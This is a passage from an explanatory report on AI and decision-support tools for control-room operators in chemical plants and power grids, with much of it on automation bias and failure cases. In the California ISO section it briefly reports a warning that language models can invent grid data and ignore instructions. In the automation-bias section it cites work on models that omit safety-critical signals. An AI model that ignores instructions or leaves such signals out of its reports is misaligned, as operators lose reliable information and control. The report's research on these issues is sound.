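The suggestion box could show the probable cause and the right steps before the first alarm. People who had the AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and followed the prescribed control actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and opened fewer plant diagrams. Eye tracking showed they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. They reported less workload, but scored lower on both measures of situation awareness.

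The AI group worked faster, but its outcomes were not clearly better. The two groups recovered the plant about equally often and had similar consequences, such as shutdowns and overheating. The group without AI scored higher on overall performance. This result is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues define the measure in one place by recovery time, where the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

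The results from Abbas and colleagues also call for caution because they compared group averages on a chart without testing whether the differences were significant. They give a total of 47 participants, but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. They report better situation awareness in the abstract, but their comparison of the groups shows the opposite.

The awareness scores may not be fully comparable either. According to Amazu and colleagues, researchers questioned participants during each run and scored their answers. They asked most groups which alarm to check first and why it had gone off, but their questions for the AI group included what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Answers to those questions could overstate or understate how well participants understood the plant, depending on how much attention they had paid to the suggestion.

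People in the AI group who acknowledged the suggestions more often tended to have better situation awareness. The advice may have helped them understand the plant, or people already following events closely may have found the advice easier to use. A few participants relied only on the suggestions, while others checked them against the procedures or ignored them. Participants who thought it was important to check the AI opened more plant diagrams.

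This experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the early warning, because the warning and the advice arrived together. A third group with a warning but no advice would have helped separate their effects. The AI was a small system built for three faults in one simulated plant, so its quality is weak evidence of what current AI could do. Its effects on attention are more likely to apply to newer systems, since a better suggestion gives people even less reason to look elsewhere.

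### Known faults, unknown faults and mixed results

The table compares the main results with those for the traditional display or for people without the extra help.

| Change | Speed | Accuracy or success | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer display, ethylene site | 41% less time | More faults solved | No result given | More faults noticed before an alarm |
| Ecological display, petrochemical simulator | Faster | Better diagnosis when it included task information | No result given | No result given |
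| Ecological display, nuclear simulator | Not scored separately | Better only before the alarm in unforeseen faults | Lower | Mixed results |
| Software that finds procedures | 25% less time | 25% fewer errors | Lower | No result given |
| AI advice, formaldehyde plant | Faster | More accurate actions, similar outcomes | Lower | Lower |

Lower workload is usually welcome. An operator who no longer has to search for a graph, for example, has more time to think about the plant. But workload may also fall because the operator copies settings from a suggestion box and thinks less. This does little harm while the advice is right, but it leaves the operator less prepared to take over when the advice is wrong.

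The type of fault also matters. Experts at Joffre chose faults that had happened before, and the faults in the formaldehyde plant all had written procedures, so both experiments tested help with faults that designers could prepare for. Only the Halden study deliberately compared faults that procedures covered with faults they did not, and its ecological displays helped with those not covered. A task list built from templates would probably help mainly with faults that procedures cover, but none of these experiments tested one against faults its designers had not foreseen.

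The third fault in the formaldehyde plant gives a hint of what might happen. The reactor's temperature rose, and the first remedy, adjusting the cooling water, did not work. During a flood of alarms, participants had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor under control in the meantime. People with AI advice had trouble recovering the plant and setting the controls as the AI suggested. All the groups rated their procedures lower than before, and the AI group's rating fell most, from 4.26 for the first fault to 3.10. This was the hardest fault and always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

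### How much carries over to a real shift?

Simulators let researchers repeat the same dangerous fault with many operators, which no working plant could allow. But they also change how people behave. In a paper for the OECD NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom notes that research laboratories may not resemble real control rooms. Researchers may also create unrealistic conditions, such as freezing the simulation to ask questions. At Halden, the freeze came just before the first alarm, which could have made operators more alert on every display.

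Participants in all these trials also knew that something would probably go wrong within minutes, whereas an operator on a real shift may watch a stable plant for weeks. A display that makes a small leak visible helps only if somebody is looking, so operators on a real night shift would probably notice fewer faults early than the 48% noticed at Joffre. The advantage over the traditional display may carry over to real shifts better than the 48% figure, because both groups were equally prepared for trouble.

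The Joffre team combined the trial's results with the plant's past incidents and their costs, and estimated that the newer display could save about $800,000 a year, according to Chemical Processing. The estimate assumes that operators would improve as much on an ordinary shift as in the simulator. It is reasonable, but NOVA did not use the plant's accounts to measure actual savings.

The participants also differed in their experience with the equipment. The operators at Joffre had used their displays for years, which makes their results more relevant to daily work. The volunteers in Turin had 30 to 45 minutes of training, and most had never worked in a control room. More practice might make them better at using AI advice, or less likely to check it. Sessions of 15 to 18 minutes are too short to show which, or whether operators who rely on an assistant for years lose skills.

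Of the changes tested, displays that bring related information together have the best support. They have helped professional operators in both petrochemical and nuclear simulators, although the size of the benefit is uncertain and the Halden gain was narrow. Evidence for AI advice and automatic procedure selection comes mostly from experiments with students, and simply moving procedures from paper to a screen has shown no clear benefit.

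None of these experiments combined ranked tasks, forecasts and a single interface. The display at Joffre brought information together but did not rank problems. The AI in the formaldehyde plant predicted a fault shortly before its alarm and ranked possible actions, but participants did not have to choose among several forecast problems with different deadlines. Chemical plant operators also get much less notice of most faults than grid operators get of congestion from a weather forecast.

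A fuller test could follow the one nuclear plants run before a new control room enters service, in which trained crews use the finished equipment and software together in realistic scenarios. Trueba Alonso recommends that observers record workload, teamwork, the time operators spend moving between screens, and whether they keep the plant safe. He also warns that serious problems are hard to fix at that stage, so designers should test the parts earlier. An early test of a task-based assistant could give two groups of operators the same forecasts and displays, but give only one group a ranked list. The test should include some false forecasts and at least one real fault that has no card.

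## What have grid operators' trials of AI assistants found?

No published trial with grid operators appears to come close to meeting that test. The best-documented one found that Dutch operators could use an AI tool easily, but it didn't measure whether the tool improved their decisions. An earlier American study had one participant, who often ignored the tool's advice. Assistants built on language models now help with planning at one large American grid operator, but the published account of their benefits comes from the supplier and mostly covers speed.

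### How GridOptions finds a range of plans

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the first AI-based tools in a working grid control room. It recommends, up to a day ahead, changes to the connections inside substations to prevent congestion. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation and pushes some of the power onto other lines. This costs very little, whereas the grid company has to compensate a power station for reducing its output.

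*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid with little spare capacity and many new solar parks. The tool looks for plans that set the layout of all nine substations for every time step of the next day and keep line loading low, both with everything working and after any single failure. It also tries to limit how often operators have to switch layouts, how much they change each time and how many couplers are open.

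The program first calculates the flows for every allowed layout at every time step, using a fast, simplified method that ignores voltage problems. It then keeps the layouts that stay within safe limits for longest, starting with the longest-lasting one. Next, it finds the time of day that its chosen layouts cover least and adds the longest-lasting layout for that time. It repeats this until every time step has enough choices.

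The next stage works like a route planner. Each point on the map is one layout at one time, and the cost of moving to the next point depends on the line loading and the switching needed. The program finds the cheapest route through the day, then searches again many times with different weights on the goals. A simplified example with two goals shows why the weights matter:

cost = highest line loading in per cent + w × number of switching actions

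| Plan | Highest loading | Switching actions | Cost if w = 0.5 | Cost if w = 2 | Cost if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 | 99.5 | 101 | 105 |
| B | 92% | 3 | 93.5 | 98 | 110 |
| C | 87% | 8 | 91 | 103 | 135 |

Plan C ranks best when switching is given little weight, Plan B when it is given moderate weight, and Plan A when it is given a lot. A program that uses one fixed weight for switching would show the operator only one of these plans.

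Many of the resulting plans are nearly identical, so the program sorts them by which substations they switch, usually into four or five groups. From each group it keeps the best plan for each goal, the best all-round plan and a few that need switching at the fewest times of day. That leaves 20 to 30 plans, which the program checks with a full simulation. The variety is useful because operators may have information the program lacks. If a crew is working at one substation, for instance, the operator can choose a plan that doesn't switch that substation.

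When TenneT first introduced the tool, however, operators did not get new plans every day. The calculation took too long, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they could use it safely, which Viebahn and colleagues warned could overload them. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of plans they would recognise, although this reduced the variety. The software tests the shortlist against each day's forecast. Engineers run the wider search separately and update the shortlist about once a month, after going through the new plans with operators.

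Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. A 15% cut would bring a line from 110% of its limit to about 94%. These results come from simulations based on forecasts, and the team left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later paper.

### Eight operators try GridOptions

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Two of the five authors worked at TenneT, and the European Union partly funded the study. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding an overloaded line, in a separate session in the control room. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, with help or not at all.

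None of the eight operators failed a task, and four completed everything without help. Two asked a question about the drawings that show which switches to operate, and the other two needed help more often. All eight filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and whether they would accept the tool in daily work.

Three of the operators then returned for a second session. The researchers gave them a few broader tasks, recorded how they used the tool and asked about workload and usability. The researchers chose two of these operators because they had done very well in the first session, so unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, but the third had done less well.

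| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99 | 3 |

The score of 90 for task success is the most solid result. The sample was small, but it included all eight users of the tool, so the score doesn't depend on who volunteered. It shows that these operators could navigate the tool, but not that they chose good plans, because the researchers had defined the correct steps for the tasks in advance.

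A workload score of zero means all three operators gave the lowest possible ratings. They had no phone calls, alarms or deadlines to deal with, and two of them were among the most capable users. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the workload would be on a busy evening shift. A later version of the tool also could not do better on this measure, even if it were much easier to use.

GridOptions scored high on usability, but the operators gave it only middling marks for how well it was integrated. It adds another application to the many they already have. The operators followed almost exactly the steps the designers expected, but they sometimes skipped the switch drawings because they already knew what to switch.

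The trust score of 69 is harder to interpret. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help them. Whether the score is too low or too high depends on how often the tool's plans are good, which the study did not test. Viebahn and colleagues note that they included no case in which the AI gave worse advice. An operator who accepted every plan without checking could therefore have scored just as well as a careful one.

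The study also did not compare the tool with the operators' usual method. Eight people would have been enough to detect a large benefit. Each operator could have planned similar days with and without the tool, and experts could have scored the plans without knowing which were which. If the tool made no difference, each operator would have had an even chance of doing better with it, and the chance of at least seven of the eight doing so would have been 9 in 256, or about 3.5%. Such a result would therefore have been reasonable evidence that the tool helped.

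### An overload the forecast missed

During an ordinary shift at TenneT, operators had to judge whether predicted overloads would really happen, a problem that the usability test left out. Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts and talked to four of them as they worked. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and didn't include reasons for the problems they predicted. Operators compared them with the weather, electricity prices and maintenance schedules. If prices were about to fall, for example, they might wait for power companies to reduce their output.

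During one shift, the load on part of the grid rose to 110%. The operator began preparing a backup plan and opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there. When the load reached 120%, alarms confirmed that the overload was serious. The operator worked out two ways to reroute the power and tested both in a simulation, but neither solved the problem.

GridOptions uses data from the same forecasting software, so it could hardly have prepared a plan for this overload. A ranked list of forecast tasks would have omitted it too. The operator found the problem by watching the live grid and then had to search several systems for the cause.

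Koster's thesis proposes an interface that would let operators direct the search. They could choose an area, set a time limit for the calculation and lock the substations they didn't want to change. The screen would show how well each saved plan held up as new forecasts arrived. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) adapts this approach to three situations.

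A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator and the software would explore several possible futures and look for a plan that works in more than one. With a few hours left, they would build a plan in stages, so that the operator could start with a small change and add others if the overload grew. After a sudden failure, the operator would narrow the search to one area and ask for a plan within five minutes.

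The design addresses GridOptions' one-way advice, and its staged plans suit uncertain forecasts well. But staff shortages and busy schedules kept operators from testing it, so Koster relied on engineers and researchers for feedback. One comment was that the search should ideally run by itself once somebody has set the limits, which would remove much of the interaction the design is meant to provide. Operators might agree, since directing the search would add to their work.

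### One engineer and an early recommender

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a prototype assistant called ACAT at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. ACAT used a neural network to recommend what to do when the loss of one line or transformer would overload others or upset the voltage. The only participant, a power systems research engineer with control-room experience, worked both with and without the assistant.

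The laboratory's companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes the same set-up, also with one participant, and reports much the same results. The two papers almost certainly cover one trial, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The engineer trained for part of a day on a standard test grid, then worked through seven scenarios in a realistic control room. He solved each one with ACAT and without it, on different days, and could always consult a paper manual. These are his times in seconds, leaving out repeat runs without the tool:

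| Difficulty | Without ACAT | With ACAT |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) |
| Easy | 462 | 103 |
| Easy | 417 | 630 |
| Medium | 468 | 918 |
| Medium | 605 | 721 |
| Medium | 289 | 148 |
| Hard | 560 | 746 |

The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, and the overall difference was not significant. Practice probably mattered more than the tool. When he repeated three of the scenarios without ACAT, his times fell from 462–591 seconds to 150–194 seconds. With such a large learning effect and only one participant, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm.

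The engineer's comments are more useful than his times. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It also too often suggested cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. He solved every scenario without doing so. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. In five of the seven scenarios he trusted the tool less than the manual, by about one point on a five-point scale.

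His heart rate suggested that he was working slightly harder with the tool in several scenarios, although his own workload ratings hardly differed. His solutions were about equally good with and without it. In one run with ACAT, he found a plan that removed every problem in the simulator, but he skipped a step when carrying it out because he was confident that the grid didn't need it, and part of the problem remained. An assistant could prevent this kind of mistake by checking the actions an operator takes as well as those it recommends.

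ACAT was an early prototype trained on one grid with a fixed layout. Its performance in 2022 does not show what AI can do now. The complaints about names and operating practice still matter, because even a much better program would be hard to use if it ignored how operators work.

### A European project with 62 measures

A larger European test, the AI4REALNET project on AI for power, rail and air traffic networks, runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. The project covers three arrangements: people in full control, people and AI learning from each other, and AI in full control.

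Bessa's *AINETUS* lists the main functions of the project's interface, InteractiveAI, as a live view of the network, a history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions the operator can adopt. The interface relies on programs that have learned by trial and error to control a simulated grid. Other parts of the system estimate how uncertain a forecast is or predict when the AI is likely to fail.

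CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the AI4REALNET project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes a test plan with 62 measures and 12 scenarios. The measures cover the AI's reliability and efficiency, and how quickly it recovers after a simulated failure or cyberattack. They also cover workload, trust and user experience, which researchers would measure through InteractiveAI. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

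The plan is broader than TenneT's test and includes the disturbances that test lacked. But with 62 measures, some will probably look good by chance. If an assistant made no difference and researchers tested each measure at the usual 5% significance threshold, about three would still appear to show an effect. The results would be more convincing if the project named one or two main measures in advance, such as the number of overloads that operators fail to prevent.

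No results from trials of InteractiveAI with working operators appear to be public as of December 2026. The official report describes the protocols for testing people but gives only technical results, such as one AI program outperforming others. CORDIS lists the GridOptions evaluation among the project's publications, so that evaluation, with its eight operators, is the project's main public evidence on how grid operators use AI.

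The project planned to combine its software on a computer at RTE in April 2026, with further releases up to March 2027, according to Bessa. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS, the project's open-source software, grew out of two uses on electricity grids: managing congestion, and moving the assistant from a simulator to real operation, where it must warn the operator if poor data prevent it from working alone. Other grid companies can use the open code to run their own trials, which would help because each has only a few operators to test.

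### A British project on alarm displays

Britain's system operator, NESO, is working on the simpler question of how to display information so that engineers notice and understand it. Its £400,000 project, *Future Operator Console*, began in September 2024 and was due to end in September 2026. The project covers details such as text size, colour, screen size and how to show missing or uncertain data. One proposal is a small symbol for each substation that shows its state and any alerts.

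NESO planned to test the designs in a virtual-reality copy of its control room. Researchers would measure how quickly and accurately engineers found and interpreted alerts on a virtual video wall. They could compare many layouts this way without rebuilding a working control room. The first experiments were due in autumn 2025.

By May 2025 the project had produced guidelines and an outline of the experiment, but no measurements. Later results do not appear to be public, though licensed British energy networks can get the full reports on request. The project does not test an AI assistant, but its findings could matter for one because an operator has to notice a new task on the screen before the advice in it can help.

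### Language models reach the control room

Language models could help with a different part of the job, finding and explaining information. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), who work mainly at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, proposed an assistant that would read procedures, suggest actions, test them on a simulated copy of the grid and explain the results. They note that North American reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages, and operators must also follow regional and company rules. An operator can't search all of that by hand during an emergency.

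The proposal leaves every decision to a person, because the software can't be legally accountable. Its only test result is for a narrower task, in which a small language model matched the different names that control rooms and planning departments often use for the same equipment. A simulation based on the matched data closely reproduced a real system event. Something similar would have helped the engineer who had to translate ACAT's numbers. But no operators took part in the test, so the report gives no evidence about their decisions.

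By 2026, developers were building agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps and use other software. An agent might detect a possible overload, run a simulation, look up the relevant procedure and draft a recommendation. Access to a conventional simulator is important because it applies the laws of physics and can show that a plausible suggestion would overload another line.

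The most advanced example is at the California ISO, which operates most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes agents there that check requests to take power stations and lines out of service. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the software, so this is a vendor's account of results that a California ISO speaker presented at a conference.

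The California ISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day. Reviewing a day's requests takes staff about 40 hours. Each night, one AI agent checks the next day's requests against past cases and possible effects on the market, and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors important outages during the day and sends an alert if conditions change. Staff see the evidence and make the final decisions.

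According to Khuhro, the software analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second, and finding a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Both claims are plausible for current AI. But the eight minutes are computer time and the 40 hours are staff time, so comparing them doesn't show how much work the agents save. Khuhro doesn't report how many staff hours the reviews take now, how many problems the agents miss or how many harmless requests they flag. The number of alerts the third agent sends is also missing, and it matters because each alert adds to what staff have to read.

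Unlike dispatchers handling alarms, reviewers also have hours or days to check a request, and a mistake may be found before the outage begins. The California results are therefore good evidence that a large grid operator finds agents useful enough to run every night, but weak evidence about how a dispatcher would use them in an alarm flood.

Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a notice from the European electricity industry's association, describes an agent that works across the separate programs in a distribution control room and briefs the operator. The company that makes it, Enline, says it reduces the work of starting and interpreting studies by hand. The idea is close to hypervision, but tests with operators would be needed to show a benefit.

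Research groups are more cautious. According to Khuhro, Pacific Northwest's speaker at the same conference warned that language models can invent types of grid data and may ignore instructions. The laboratory's newer design has the agent follow the steps an operator would take, then rerun the failure analysis on its own recommendation. This check would catch some bad advice, provided the data are current.

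*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents connected to RTE's simulation software that can set up a study, run it and retrieve the results. Picault and Goubet call this a first step and outline an evaluation that would combine technical measures with feedback from practitioners. Grid studies are a sensible place to start because engineers can repeat one if the agent makes a mistake.

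The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers several research agents for power grids. GridMind and X-GridAgent let people request simulations in ordinary language. DrAgent shows its reasoning about a fault step by step so that an operator can check it, and GAIA gives advice but leaves the decision to the dispatcher. These features should make the agents easier to supervise. No public trial appears to have compared dispatchers' decisions with and without such an agent.

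## What can go wrong when software decides what operators see?

When software ranks problems and hides the signals behind them, operators depend on it to choose correctly. It can leave out a problem, produce a list too long to work through, or stop working without anyone noticing. Operators who follow it every day may also lose the skills they would need without it. Designers of task-based assistants have answers to most of these objections, but researchers have tested few of them.

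### The problem without a card

An alarm that an operator ignores stays on the alarm list, where a colleague or the next shift can still find it. But if the software doesn't create a card for a problem, the screen looks the same as it would if the problem didn't exist. This can happen when the forecast misses the problem, its probability stays just below the threshold, or the software groups its alarms under the wrong cause.

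Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without checking. Following wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out is an omission error. Many experiments can detect only commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, couldn't measure omission errors because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct anything.

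In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a direct test of omission errors with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

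| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 82% correct responses | 94% correct responses |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3% missed | 41% missed |
| 6 with wrong instructions | Not applicable | 65% followed |

The aid improved the overall score from 84 to 89 correct responses. The students underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than students who had no aid, although the gauges and map showed every event. Warning operators that an assistant is imperfect may therefore do little to keep them checking for events it misses.

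These rates give a rough idea of when an aid does more harm than good. For every 100 events the aid announced, people responded correctly to about 13 more. For every 100 it didn't announce, they missed about 38 more. If all events matter equally and people rely on the aid to the same extent, it helps overall if it misses fewer than about 25% of events (13 / (13 + 38)). If the events it misses are ten times as serious as the rest, the limit falls to about 3% (13 / (13 + 380)). On a grid, the problems software misses could well be the more serious ones, because unusual faults are the hardest to prepare for.

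Skitka also tested several remedies with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some had to verify every instruction, some learned about automation bias, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither these measures nor a second person significantly reduced omission errors, but learning about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. The result for pairs is discouraging for control rooms with two operators on shift, although the second student was also busy with multiplication problems.

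Professionals doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weaker when experts did realistic tasks, and several studies that found the bias used paid online participants with little reason to be careful.

Even experts can make commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A real product would probably make fewer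 mistakes than the simulated one, which was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

Assistants built on language models might also leave things out because they have been given a specific task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines models that omit safety-critical signals they would report without such a task. Based on earlier work on automation bias, the paper predicts that a clinician would probably not find the omitted signal independently. The prediction applies equally to an operator who asks an assistant about one overloaded line.

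### Do operators look at the raw data?

The designers argue that operators could still find a problem the software had missed, because they could add their own tasks and open the original applications. A TenneT operator did find an overload missing from the forecast, but that operator was used to watching the live grid, and someone who has worked from a task list for years may not be.

Operators may also open the data and still not understand it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and the student had to find the cause and order a repair. Three groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth had none. All four groups could click on the readings needed to check a diagnosis.

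In one experiment, an aid that helped students diagnose faults was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each group with the aid accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, but those who caught the mistake slowed down.

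In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but four of these five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. An assistant could record that an operator opened the data, but not whether the operator had taken it in.

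People are less likely to check when it takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more work. In the chemical-plant experiments on false alarms, students with a third task checked fewer alarms. Operators are therefore least likely to open the raw data during a busy shift, when a mistake by the assistant could do the most harm.

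Adding a task by hand takes effort too, and operators can add tasks only for problems they have noticed. No published experiment appears to have measured how often they would add tasks during an alarm flood. A permanent overview of the grid next to the task list seems a better safeguard than a link to the data, because operators would need a reason to open the link.

There is better evidence for having operators practice with an assistant that sometimes fails. In the second life-support experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. Trust gradually recovered after the first failure, but in the groups that worked longest, students who had seen a failure kept checking more thoroughly than those who had not. Operators could get this experience in a training simulator, where some sessions should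 include a problem for which the assistant shows no card.

Operators also need to hear about real misses. For *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues gave 68 people an imperfect collision warning system for drones. When the researchers made misses as noticeable as false alarms, both reduced trust by a similar amount. In a control room, a miss is usually much less noticeable than a false alarm. A short report after each shift could list problems for which no card appeared, including those that operators solved themselves.

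### Losing skill and overview

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary work because something has already gone wrong, but operators who mostly watch a machine get little practice.

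Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of knowledge that suffer when a machine controls the process. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire it by acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't fully replace that practice. The other is an up-to-date picture of the plant, including predictions and plans. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine may not have that time.

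She also expected the manual skills of early users to hide the problem, because they had learned to run the plant before it was automated. The next generation would not have those skills. A trial with today's grid operators could therefore make an assistant look safer than it would be in 20 years.

The life-support experiment gives some evidence that people lose skill when an aid does the work for them. After two hours with an aid, all the groups had to work without it. Students who had made the repairs and adjustments themselves had become better at keeping oxygen within its limits. Those whose aid had made them did slightly worse than at the start, though their ability to diagnose faults didn't suffer. Manzey and colleagues note that real loss of skill develops over months or years, so the experiment may underestimate it.

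Comparable measurements from grid control rooms are hard to find. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, used interviews and questionnaires to study how control-room work in the power industry is changing. Operators now spend more time acting and less time monitoring because power systems have become more volatile, but automation is expected to make their work more passive again. Svensson recommends training operators regularly so they can still run the system by hand. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that grid engineers now rely on experience to search for remedies, which they test in simulations. An assistant that supplies remedies would give engineers less practice at finding and testing their own.

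Another proposed answer is to offer several options and let the operator choose. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by giving evidence for and against each option. This is sensible because operators have to compare the plans and can use what they know about the day. But TenneT's usability test couldn't show whether the approach works, because it included no bad advice.

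The life-support experiment gives a reason for doubt. One group received only a diagnosis, another also received a list of actions, and the third had an aid that carried out the actions after confirmation. All three groups accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often, although with 14 students in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. None of the aids offered competing diagnoses, so the experiment didn't directly test the GridOptions approach. A better test would give operators several plans based on the same faulty data and count how many operators look for another plan.

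Comparing options also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. The engineer who tested ACAT had a similar complaint. Options with evidence are probably most useful the day before a decision, when operators have time to study them, and least useful when only five minutes remain.

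### Qantas flight 32

A well-ordered list can still be too long. On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed out of Singapore, and debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how the crew dealt with the failures and landed safely.

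The A380's warning system, ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitor), detects failures and displays a message for each with the steps the pilots should take. If there are several failures, it orders the messages by priorities the designers set in advance, with red warnings before amber cautions. The pilots complete or clear one procedure and move on to the next. The display resembles a ranked list of task cards, since each message gives a problem and what to do about it.

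That day, the messages covered the engines, hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel. The crew flew a holding pattern near the airport and took about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three for that flight, because two senior captains were carrying out checks. This let some of them follow the messages while others flew the aircraft or considered the wider situation.

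ECAM could use only what its sensors measured. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel streaming from under the wing in a trail about half a metre wide, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew decided not to move more fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they weren't sure the damaged system could do so safely. They also had to work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway with its damaged brakes and wings.

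The list helped the crew deal with each failure, but they had to work out the aircraft's overall condition themselves. They had time to do this because the aircraft could still fly. Operators can't pause a power grid while they work through 50 minutes of cards. Ranking cards by the latest time each task can start would help, as would combining cards that share a cause, but both methods could fail when a fault is unfamiliar. An assistant therefore needs to give operators a short summary of what still works and a way to set the whole list aside.

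### The alarms that stopped in 2003

A software failure can be harder to notice than a long list of alarms. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators' screens still showed measurements from the grid, but new alarms no longer appeared, and the operators had no indication why. A joint American and Canadian task force investigated that day's blackout and reconstructed what happened next.

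| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm software stops |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line sags into a tree and switches off |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third line does the same |
| About 3:42 p.m. | Operators realise that their alarm system has failed |
| 4:06 p.m. | Another major line switches off, and the failures spread quickly |

All three lines were carrying less than their limits when they touched trees that FirstEnergy should have cut back. As each line switched off, its load moved to the others. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and for a long time believed their grid was in order. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

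Computer staff knew about part of the problem, the failure of two servers, and restarted them at about 3:08. The servers then appeared healthy, but the alarm program still wasn't working, and nobody checked with the operators. The task force also blamed uncut trees, the company's poor understanding of its own grid, and inadequate support from the regional coordinator. Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, but they would have given the operators about an hour to act, for example by cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

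Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. She answered that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An assistant could follow this rule by sending a test card every five minutes from each source application, through the ranking software, to the operator's screen. If a test card didn't arrive within six minutes, a separate device would sound an alarm. The test has to cover the whole path because FirstEnergy's servers were running again while the alarm program was not, so checking only the servers would have missed the failure.

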